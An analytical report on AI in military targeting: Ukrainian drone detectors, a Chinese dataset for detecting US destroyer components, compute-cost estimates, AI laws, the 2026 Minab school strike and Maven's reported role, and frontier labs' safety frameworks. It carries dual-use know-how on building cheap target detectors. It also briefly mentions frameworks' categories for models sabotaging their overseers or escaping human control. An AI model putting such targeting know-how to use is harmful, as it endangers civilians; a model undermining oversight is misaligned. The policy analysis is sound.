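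Fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective, and dense city streets confuse both software and trained operators. Ukraine also uses narrow perception systems that work by sound, such as Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook but doesn't define the rate. Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon to train the software to recognize it.

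Ukraine's models have lost accuracy in new surroundings, as Maven's did. In 2022 a team of volunteers, later part of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence under the name Avengers, trained models on footage from cameras along major roads. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine, because the drone footage that replaced the roadside video had different angles, resolutions and object sizes. The team now trains many small models, each for a particular kind of footage. It also keeps a separate test set with tanks under netting, in bushes and in unusual colors. This is a good test because it can show how a model handles difficult images it did not see in training.

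Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that varied training images may not be enough. If developers train a model on images from many regions but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, each adjustment fits the model more closely to Europe, and it may do worse in the tropics than its training data would suggest. Ukraine's frequent retraining has the same drawback, so a detector tuned every few weeks for the Donbas could be a poor choice for an army that buys it to fight elsewhere.

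Gupta, Walker and colleagues measured a drop of this kind in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024). They used a Chinese dataset they had found online, named *Zhousidun* after the Chinese term for the American Aegis air-defense system. Its 608 images mostly show US destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. The researchers trained a standard detector on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. The detector scored 0.926 on mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

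They then tested the detector on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea, and its score fell to 0.45. About 87% of its detections were correct, but it found only 26% of the components. It found 18% when the ship was viewed from angles like a satellite's. The researchers thought it unlikely that any military would field such a model, though they called it a great starting point for a better one.

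### The case against compute thresholds

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) uses *Zhousidun* and the drones in Ukraine as its two main examples to criticize the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power its developers used to build it. That belief shaped President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also shaped US export controls on advanced chips, including a January 2025 rule that used training compute to define frontier AI.

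Gupta and Reddie object that an adversary can build a dangerous system with a small model, good data and ordinary hardware without coming near the threshold. They also argue that the government never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, so nobody could test whether a rule prevented it, and the rules became easy to bargain away. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January rule, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

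Their examples support the first objection, though less neatly than they suggest. They write that Ukraine is deploying models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on Jetson Orin boards. The gap is smaller than that, because Google has released a language model with 270 million parameters, only about a hundred times as many as a small detector has. The CSIS study they cite mentions Jetson Orin boards when discussing Vector, a reconnaissance drone that locates targets for other weapons, but describes the modules on strike drones as small, inexpensive chips. That helps their case, since an even weaker computer can guide the weapon.

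Gupta and Reddie also write that the *Zhousidun* dataset "was created to train an object detection model" to identify and target ships' radar and missile components. The 2024 study, which both of them worked on, was much less certain, and listed a university researcher, a navy computer scientist and an undergraduate trying to impress employers as possible makers. The dataset is weak evidence of a Chinese weapons program, but it suggests that an outsider can start building a naval target detector from pictures on the internet.

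### What a detector costs to train

The arithmetic is more persuasive than the examples. Suppose a detector needs 30 billion operations to process one image, and its developers train it on 118,000 images, 300 times each. Training takes about three times as much computation per image as running the model, because the software must also work out how to adjust each parameter.

- Processing every image once takes 30 billion × 118,000, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations.
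- Processing the set 300 times takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸.
- Adding the cost of the adjustments brings the total to about 3.2 × 10¹⁸.

One graphics card sustaining 10 trillion operations a second would finish in less than four days. The same card would need almost 32,000 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

The result hardly depends on the assumptions. In the table, the heavier run uses a model with 5.5 times the operations per image, images with four times as many pixels, ten times as many images and ten complete attempts. According to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, the US company Enabled Intelligence is set to use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage to train AI for drones. The last row assumes that the company trains the 30-billion-operation detector on one image from each second of that footage, using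 each image 300 times.

| Training run | Operations | Fraction of 10²⁵ | Fraction of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large detector on the 557 *Zhousidun* images, 200 passes | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| The detector in the example | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 31 million |
| The heavier run | 7 × 10²¹ | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 14,000 |
| One image per second from 500,000 hours of video, 300 passes | 4.9 × 10²² | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |

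The *Zhousidun* row assumes 165 billion operations per image, the usual figure for the model that Gupta, Walker and colleagues used. If that model was first trained on a large set of everyday pictures, as these detectors often are, the total training compute would be several hundred times higher, but still only about 1/500,000 of 10²⁵ operations.

Labeled pictures are much harder to get than computing power. According to the 2024 study, how good a military model is increasingly depends on its data, because everybody uses the same public code. That makes one part of Gupta and Reddie's proposal hard to apply. They would count a system as weaponized if it can do harm immediately or after modest changes, but not a crop-monitoring model that needs "substantial retraining" before it can find military targets. But retraining a detector on a few hundred pictures takes very little computing. Someone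 who had the pictures could turn a crop-monitoring model into a weak tank detector in an afternoon, so its status under their definition would depend on who holds the data.

### Which AI laws apply to it

Lowering the compute thresholds would not bring a tank detector under these laws, because a detector does not meet their definitions of a general-purpose or foundation model, however much compute is used to train it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. General-purpose models must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a foundation model as one designed for generality of output.

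Another part of the AI Act covers narrow systems regardless of their training compute. It lists high-risk uses, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces. Developers of those systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. A small vision model could be subject to these rules, but under Article 2 the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

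The word "exclusively" means that the Act could still cover civilian uses of software that armies also use. Skydio, an American company that has sent about a thousand drones to Ukraine, first developed its recognition software to follow athletes, and its current model also serves public safety agencies. If a company sold the same software to a European police force and a European army, the police use could fall under the Act while the army's use would not. The army could benefit indirectly from the company's tests for the police, but those tests might reveal little about how well the software recognizes camouflaged vehicles in snow.

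The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to model developers' duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but military targeting is not one of the four they must always assess.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the ways a frontier model could cause such an incident is by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a person did it, which could describe an AI system that picked its own human targets. The law still wouldn't apply to a small detector on a drone, because a detector is not a frontier model, and few drone strikes kill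 that many people at once.

SB 53 also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Pentagon used a frontier model to select targets, the exception would apply as long as the strikes were lawful, which a court might have to decide after people had died. The exception does not mention foreign governments, so on its wording alone, a developer whose model helped an allied army select targets could not rely on it.

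New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. It included smaller models trained on a frontier model's output if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million. Of these laws, that clause comes closest to covering a detector trained on images labeled by a large model, but four days on one graphics card cost a tiny fraction of $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

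Illinois's SB 315 requires companies to evaluate broadly defined "catastrophic risks", according to Shoker and Dorsey. They argue that such rules have prioritized cyberattacks and CBRN weapons and have historically left out tools that support military targeting. They also object that the rules build on the AI companies' own earlier commitments, so the companies helped decide which risks counted.

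None of these laws binds the armies fighting in Ukraine. Ukraine is not an EU member, and its law and policy did not define autonomous weapons when CSIS studied the country in 2025. A European or American company could still supply either army, and its home country's AI rules would not cover how often its detector mistakes a car for a tank.

### What the thresholds were for

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that legislators wrote them to find general models whose abilities nobody could list in advance, not to regulate weapons. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and some abilities have appeared in large models that smaller ones lacked. Regulators can also check a compute figure before a model is released, when they know little else about it. A tank detector has one known job, and developers can directly measure how often it marks the wrong thing.

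This reply works well for the AI Act and SB 53. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute is an unstable substitute for defining and testing weaponization, not that it is irrelevant. The reply is weaker for export controls, because the October 2022 chip controls were meant to slow China's military modernization. Denying China the most advanced chips may hold back large models and demanding simulations, but it will not stop anyone from training a detector that needs one graphics card for four days. Controls have also struggled to keep small chips out of Russian drones. According to CSIS, 57% of the processors among 705 AI-related components recovered from the drones came from American companies.

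Gupta and Reddie propose replacing fixed thresholds with continuous tests of what AI systems can do. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. A test of target recognition could measure precision and recall when the sensors are degraded. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency, would run the testing program, and regulators would adjust export limits according to the results.

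The tests would produce the figures missing for Maven and the drones in Ukraine, but they would give export officials little to act on. If a test showed that one ordinary graphics card can train a useful target detector, an effective limit would have to include the cards in gaming computers. The results would be more useful to an army deciding whether to buy a detector or rely on it in snow.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for military systems that depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets, if that software helps decide or advise on the use of force. The rule would apply regardless of training compute and whether or not a person approved each strike. Maven's detectors and the V2U would both qualify. The Molniya might not, since software that follows a high-contrast patch can work without machine learning. That may be acceptable because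 the Molniya's operator has chosen the target. But a hand-written program that chose targets by their speed and shape would also be exempt, though its mistakes could be just as deadly.

### The four questions

- **Does the rule apply to a narrow perception system?** The rules for frontier and general-purpose models do not, because they require generality as well as compute. The AI Act's high-risk rules can apply to narrow civilian systems, but the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.
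- **Does it demand measured performance?** SB 53 and the Code of Practice require developers to assess dangerous abilities, which is a different task from measuring false alarms. The AI Act's high-risk rules require developers to declare accuracy figures, though the law sets no minimum score. For drones, the most relevant test is the one the Avengers team runs on camouflaged tanks, and no AI law requires it.
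- **Who checks?** Under all these laws the developer does most of the assessment. The EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself, and California's attorney general can seek penalties from developers who break SB 53. In Ukraine, military authorities decide which guidance modules to adopt and buy. Russia's draft strategy for unmanned aviation promises a national certification system for drones and their AI.
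- **Can it stop fielding?** The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. SB 53 requires no approval before release. New York's original bill would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. None of these powers extends to a target detector on a military drone, so any power to keep one out of use has to come from the army that buys it or from the law on weapons.

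## The Minab school strike and the part played by AI

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American air and missile campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was already sending pupils home because the war had begun. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect them, according to Airwars (2026), which has gathered testimony and news reports about the strike. An injured teacher recalled that the first missile landed at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Staff had taken some children to the prayer room for safety, and one of the missiles hit that room.

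Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same two numbers. Earlier counts were higher. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and Iranian officials said at least 175. In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the official Iranian figure from 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Iran had little reason to understate the toll, so the revision makes a toll of 156 or 157 more believable. Airwars still allows for as many as 168.

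The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Iranian media released a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. By March 11 a preliminary military investigation had concluded that the United States was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). President Trump had blamed Iran a few days earlier, and the U.S. government has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

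### A record that nobody corrected

The school stands on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and was once part of their base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that describes a commercial image from 2018 with brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

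The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the American military, still listed the building as military. It passed the record to Central Command with a code that marked the building as a target, and officers there used the outdated data to create the missiles' coordinates. The Times attributed this account to people close to the preliminary investigation. On the same day, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

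According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry.

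The targeting staff's imagery was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the playground markings had appeared, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the building, or someone saw the painted walls and trusted the record over the picture. Officers are supposed to check old DIA records against newer NGA imagery, and the investigators wanted to know why nobody had done so.

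Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had machine learning. In 1999 an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Its director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered as the CIA's workforce was "spread thin".

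### What the Pentagon has not published

The formal investigation began in March. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The Associated Press (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. On July 13, members of Congress called for the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

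By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. On October 13, Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by October 23, and it does not appear to have published the report after the November vote.

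The evidence about the strike therefore varies a good deal in quality. Anyone can check the satellite images and the video. Several news organizations reported the faulty DIA record from their own sources. The account of Maven's part comes mainly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about a report that outsiders can't read, and some of them may have wanted to shift blame onto a contractor or away from their own office. In March, other officials had told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The later account carries more weight because it comes from people involved in the review when it was nearly finished, but the report itself is still needed to confirm it.

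### A thousand targets on the first day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's total was about three times that average, and planners had the most time to prepare for that day.

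Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System since late 2024. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could go through the damage reports and draft a new list within minutes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude itself, quickly scanning and summarizing documents. The Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

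The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The figure of more than 1,000 in 24 hours counts targets hit. If both figures are right and refer to the same list, staff rejected almost none of the suggestions. Journalists may instead have turned one loose figure into two. Claude could also have suggested targets by selecting them from an existing list, without discovering any itself. Former military leaders interviewed by Albergotti said the Minab compound would have been on a list that the United States had built up over decades.

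According to Bloomberg's sources, staff fed the Minab compound into Maven along with other candidates, and the system recommended striking it on the first day. The published accounts don't identify which part of Maven produced the recommendation. It may have been Claude, a Palantir scoring formula or a filter that staff had set.

### Applying the component test

The reported fault was in the DIA's database record, which identified what the building was. A correct record would have prevented the strike, because a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. The missiles appear to have gone where the officers sent them, so better guidance would have made no difference.

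The public first suspected AI, and Claude in particular, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarreled publicly over limits on Claude's use. There is no public evidence that Claude invented the target or misread the file. A summary that began with the date of the last check might have made somebody hesitate, but it isn't known whether Claude summarized the Minab file.

Maven's ranking may have mattered more than its summaries. The school was closing as the missiles arrived, so its classrooms would probably have been empty a day later. If Maven or staff had ranked the compound lower, the same false record could have led to a strike on an empty building. The component test therefore has to cover timing as well as identity and aimpoint.

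Reviewers would normally look over each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for a computer vision comparison of satellite images. The software aligns two pictures of the same place, allows for differences in light, season and camera angle, and marks the areas that still differ. Military experts told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison for Minab.

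That procedure could have failed for two reasons. A person has to become suspicious before the software runs, and a reviewer with an old picture and a record listing the building as military had little reason to be. The older picture also has to predate the change. The walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017, so comparing a 2026 image with one from 2019 would have shown few differences. To reveal the school, the older image had to date from about 2012, or from whenever an analyst last had good grounds for calling the building military.

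Running the comparison on every site would mean that nobody had to suspect a site before it was checked, but it would create a lot of work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian and the software flags 9 of them. Bases often put up sheds and move fences, so suppose it also flags 30% of the other 990. Analysts would then have to check 306 sites, only 9 of which had become civilian. At half an hour each, that would take about 153 hours, or roughly a day for 20 people. That is a small effort for a campaign planned in advance, though the software would still miss one converted site.

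An even simpler check, without AI, would be a short program that compares each coordinate with a public map and lists every aimpoint on a school or hospital. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. The program would miss schools that are absent from the map, and an enemy could try to deceive it by adding false schools to the map. But the Minab school was on Google Maps, and a person would still decide what to do about each flag.

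### Human error or the pace of the campaign

Albergotti blames people, saying that analysts missed the change in the satellite images and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

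The claim that AI would have done better deserves some doubt. In November the testing company Vals AI ran simulations in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, classed a primary school in Iran as military 69–72% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The result shows that a strong language model can make this kind of error, but it can't show what Claude did in February, because the simulations resembled a video game and the model came out months after the strike. How often a model makes this error in real work will depend on whether it receives recent images, can search the web and is told to look for reasons not to strike.

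Others put more of the blame on speed. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening assault left less time for additional confirmations, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff also trusted Maven too much, expecting it to flag stale records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The Asser Institute, a Dutch center for international law, offers a possible reason in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), which maintains that such platforms do have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. Staff may have failed to set up such a function properly in Maven, or relied on one that Maven didn't have.

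Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing showed its software had failed, and that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. After the strike it added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and increased its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A person familiar with Palantir's work said that the new features had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders do not know how many bad records the features missed, so they cannot tell whether the features are a good check or lead staff to trust Maven too much.

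Rough arithmetic suggests that the campaign's speed did not make checking impossible. If one person can confirm a building's present use in half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or ten hours each for 50 people. At the campaign's average rate, about 22 people working eight-hour shifts could keep up. The DIA and NGA have dozens and perhaps hundreds of analysts attached to the military's regional commands. These analysts have other duties, and half an hour may be too little for a difficult site, but they could handle work on this scale. Central Command's civilian-harm team could not, because staff cuts had reduced it to one person, who would have needed almost three weeks of round-the-clock work to check 1,000 targets.

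The target could also have been checked before the first day of the war. The Minab target was a fixed building on a standing list, and the analyst's note had been available for almost seven years. Lack of time is a reasonable defense for a commander who has minutes to decide about a moving missile launcher, but a much weaker one for the people who kept this list or planned the war's opening hours.

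Speed still matters because a faster campaign acts on more of the errors already in the records. If one record in a thousand had the same fault as Minab's, a campaign of 100 strikes would probably include none of them, while a campaign of 13,000 could be expected to include 13. Maven helped the military act on far more of its records in a short time, though it did not create the false one. Albergotti similarly concedes that automation could, in the worst case, make deadly errors at scale.

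Neither people nor AI alone adequately explains the strike. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, software helped staff prepare one, and the procedure let a target go forward without a new check of what was there. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the optional vetting by intelligence agencies on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command asked for it. David Petraeus, a former head of the command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but a person who approved the target from the same old record would have added little protection.

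The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". According to the Asser Institute's analysis, a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that those responsible knowingly accepted the risk of hitting civilians. Under that reasoning, proof that staff had relied on Maven would not excuse them, and might count against them if they had known how old the data was.

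### Language models, vision models and the record

The strike is weak evidence that language models are the main danger in targeting, because removing Claude would have left the building's false label in place. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it, but a different model working from the same database would be given the same false label.

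There is no report that an object detector misidentified the school, so the Minab strike also does not support the view that narrow vision models are the real danger. No minimum accuracy score for detectors would have changed the DIA's record, and image comparison was one of the tools that might have exposed the error in it.

Both kinds of model can still cause a disaster elsewhere. Torpey describes how a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and the US military came close to boarding the vessel. Because the chatbot produced the false identification, it was the part to examine under the component test. In Minab, the part to examine was a database designed in the 1980s. A rule would have covered that database only if it required a recent check of the target itself, whatever software had put the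 target on the list.

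## The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's completely rewritten safety framework took effect on February 24, 2026, four days before the missiles hit the school in Minab. Claude was by then part of the Maven Smart System. The framework's current version, from July, includes no test of how well Claude helps people choose targets. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't test for this under their frameworks either. The companies wrote these frameworks to address other dangers, above all weapons that could kill thousands or millions of people.

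### What the companies test for

All three companies use roughly the same method. They pick a few ways a model could do enormous harm, describe the ability a model would need for each, and test new models for those abilities. If a model has or might have one of them, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block help with pathogens or tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it.

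Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it could replace the rare experts needed to create new ones. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage the work of people who rely on them and systems that could automate the research of large, top-tier teams. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, but doesn't give a number of deaths. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

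OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm more exactly, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and tests again if it changes the conditions of use so much that its earlier reports no longer apply.

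In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and said that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework sets a much lower bar for harm than the older one. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, and the Minab strike killed about three times as many. But its four categories are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a language model that recommended such a strike would fit none of them well. Loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder if a person did it, so a model that launched an attack on its own might qualify, but a model whose recommendation an officer approved probably would not.

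Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus a combined category for models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. Google doesn't quantify severe harm. In April it added lower thresholds for CBRN weapons and loss of human control, meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe. It runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions whose new abilities could undermine the earlier conclusions.

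These tests follow changes in a model's abilities, but the danger of a targeting error depends more on where and how people use the model. If the Pentagon moved a model from office paperwork to ranking targets, the model's abilities would stay the same. OpenAI might count the move as a significant change in conditions, but it would then reassess biology, cyberattacks and self-improvement. Google treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than public ones. That makes sense for biological weapons, because any new user of a public chatbot might be a terrorist. But a targeting system with a few hundred vetted users may still contribute to deaths every day.

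### Dangerous skill and dangerous error

The three companies' frameworks flag a model when it does well on tests of dangerous capabilities, whereas a target detector endangers civilians mostly when it performs badly. Google deems a model that reaches none of its thresholds an acceptable risk. The version of Maven that identified tanks in snow 30% of the time would not have raised concern under any of the three frameworks. Neither would a much better detector, because neither has the capabilities the frameworks test for, such as helping someone make a virus.

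OpenAI plans most of its safeguards around harm from malicious users and from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. Neither fits the public account of Minab, where officers relied on a false record. OpenAI also counts restricting access to trustworthy users as a possible safeguard, and a military customer would probably qualify. This restriction helps against terrorists, but it doesn't prevent harm when a trusted officer believes a wrong answer.

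An alarming test result can change what a company does. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use in which the model acts as an agent, including during training.

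On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. Fried (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that a broad release was coming soon but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

The framework was out of date by then. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the text in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No new version appears to be public. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for tightening its safeguards: the results for Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing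 power required, which OpenAI accepted partly because of its own test results. The closest parallel in Maven's history is the special operators in Somalia who gave up on its first detectors after seeing them fail in the field. They had no published threshold for when to stop.

### A target detector under OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Someone could propose that OpenAI also track the ability to find military targets in images, with a small truck detector as the test case.

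OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from frontier AI to severe harm. A detector can lead to a death in few steps, since a hurried reviewer may accept a false alarm or a drone may attack without any review. But a small detector is not frontier AI, so it does not meet this criterion unless frontier AI was involved in some other way, for instance if a large model labeled its training images.

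The requirement a detector meets most clearly is that the risk be measurable. Testers can count false alarms and misses on labeled images of the terrain it will fly over. This is more direct than OpenAI's biology evaluations, where evaluators have to infer from a model's answers whether a novice could build a weapon. OpenAI also wants the measurement to track the harm closely, so a good test would have to account for how rare the targets are and how long reviewers have to check each detection.

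Whether the harm is severe depends on whether deaths in separate events are added together, which OpenAI doesn't specify. One strike on a misidentified truck might kill a handful of people, but the total over a war could be far higher. If an army strikes 13,000 targets, a detector's errors account for 2% of them, and each wrong strike kills eight people, then 260 wrong strikes kill 2,080 people, just enough to count as thousands. OpenAI's definition also refers to people in general, so on a literal reading it would include soldiers whom the detector identified correctly.

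The detector fails the requirement that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. The Pentagon was using Maven's detectors well before 2021. A better detector would also fail, because people can build narrow detectors without frontier AI. The criterion therefore excludes all narrow software, however deadly. The exception would be if frontier models made such detectors so much cheaper or easier to build that a new group of attackers could use them.

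Finally, the harm must be felt at once or have no feasible remedy. Each death meets that condition, but the 2,080 deaths in the example would accumulate over weeks or months, and an army that investigated the first few wrong strikes could take the detector out of service. A single strike would be too small to count as severe, and a campaign that did cause severe harm would leave time to intervene. Armed forces may not use that time, since American assessments of civilian harm have not examined the technology used to select the targets. Even so, OpenAI could leave detectors out on the "net new" criterion alone.

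### A language model that ranks targets

A language model that ranks targets comes closer to meeting the criteria, because it is frontier AI and could lead to severe harm in a way that a truck detector could not. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a chatbot falsely reported that it was carrying nuclear weapon components. A similar mistake that set off a war between nuclear powers could kill thousands of people in a day, which would make the harm both severe and immediate.

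A language model is harder to test than a detector, because a detector has a fixed list of classes, while an officer can ask a language model anything and its ranking depends on the files it receives. The Vals AI simulations with an Iranian school show that such a test is possible. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the real harm, and a simulation that resembles a video game may not.

OpenAI had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Target lists are classified as well, so a company that wanted to test its model on realistic ones would need the military's help.

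It is debatable whether the harm would be net new. The CIA supplied the wrong building as a target in Belgrade without any AI, and a large state could compile 13,000 targets by employing enough analysts. But under OpenAI's wording, the scale, the cost and who is acting also matter. If 20 people with Maven can match a targeting cell of 2,000, a small army could plan a campaign that it could not have planned in 2021, and could make mistakes on the same scale. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from language models, since an NGA official credited computer vision with a larger gain.

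Given these answers, language models that rank targets would fit best in OpenAI's research categories, which are for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. OpenAI commits to studying those abilities, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. It already does this for nuclear risks and for models that can act for a long time without human direction.

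### Where Anthropic's policy comes near targeting

Anthropic names weapons development as one of four fields in which automated research could threaten international security, along with energy, robotics and AI itself. A model crosses the threshold if it can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. An AI system that designed new drone seekers for a whole arms industry might qualify, but one that selected targets would not, because the threshold concerns developing weapons rather than using them. For now, Anthropic limits its tests to AI research, because it finds that field easier to assess and expects faster AI research to lead quickly to the other threats.

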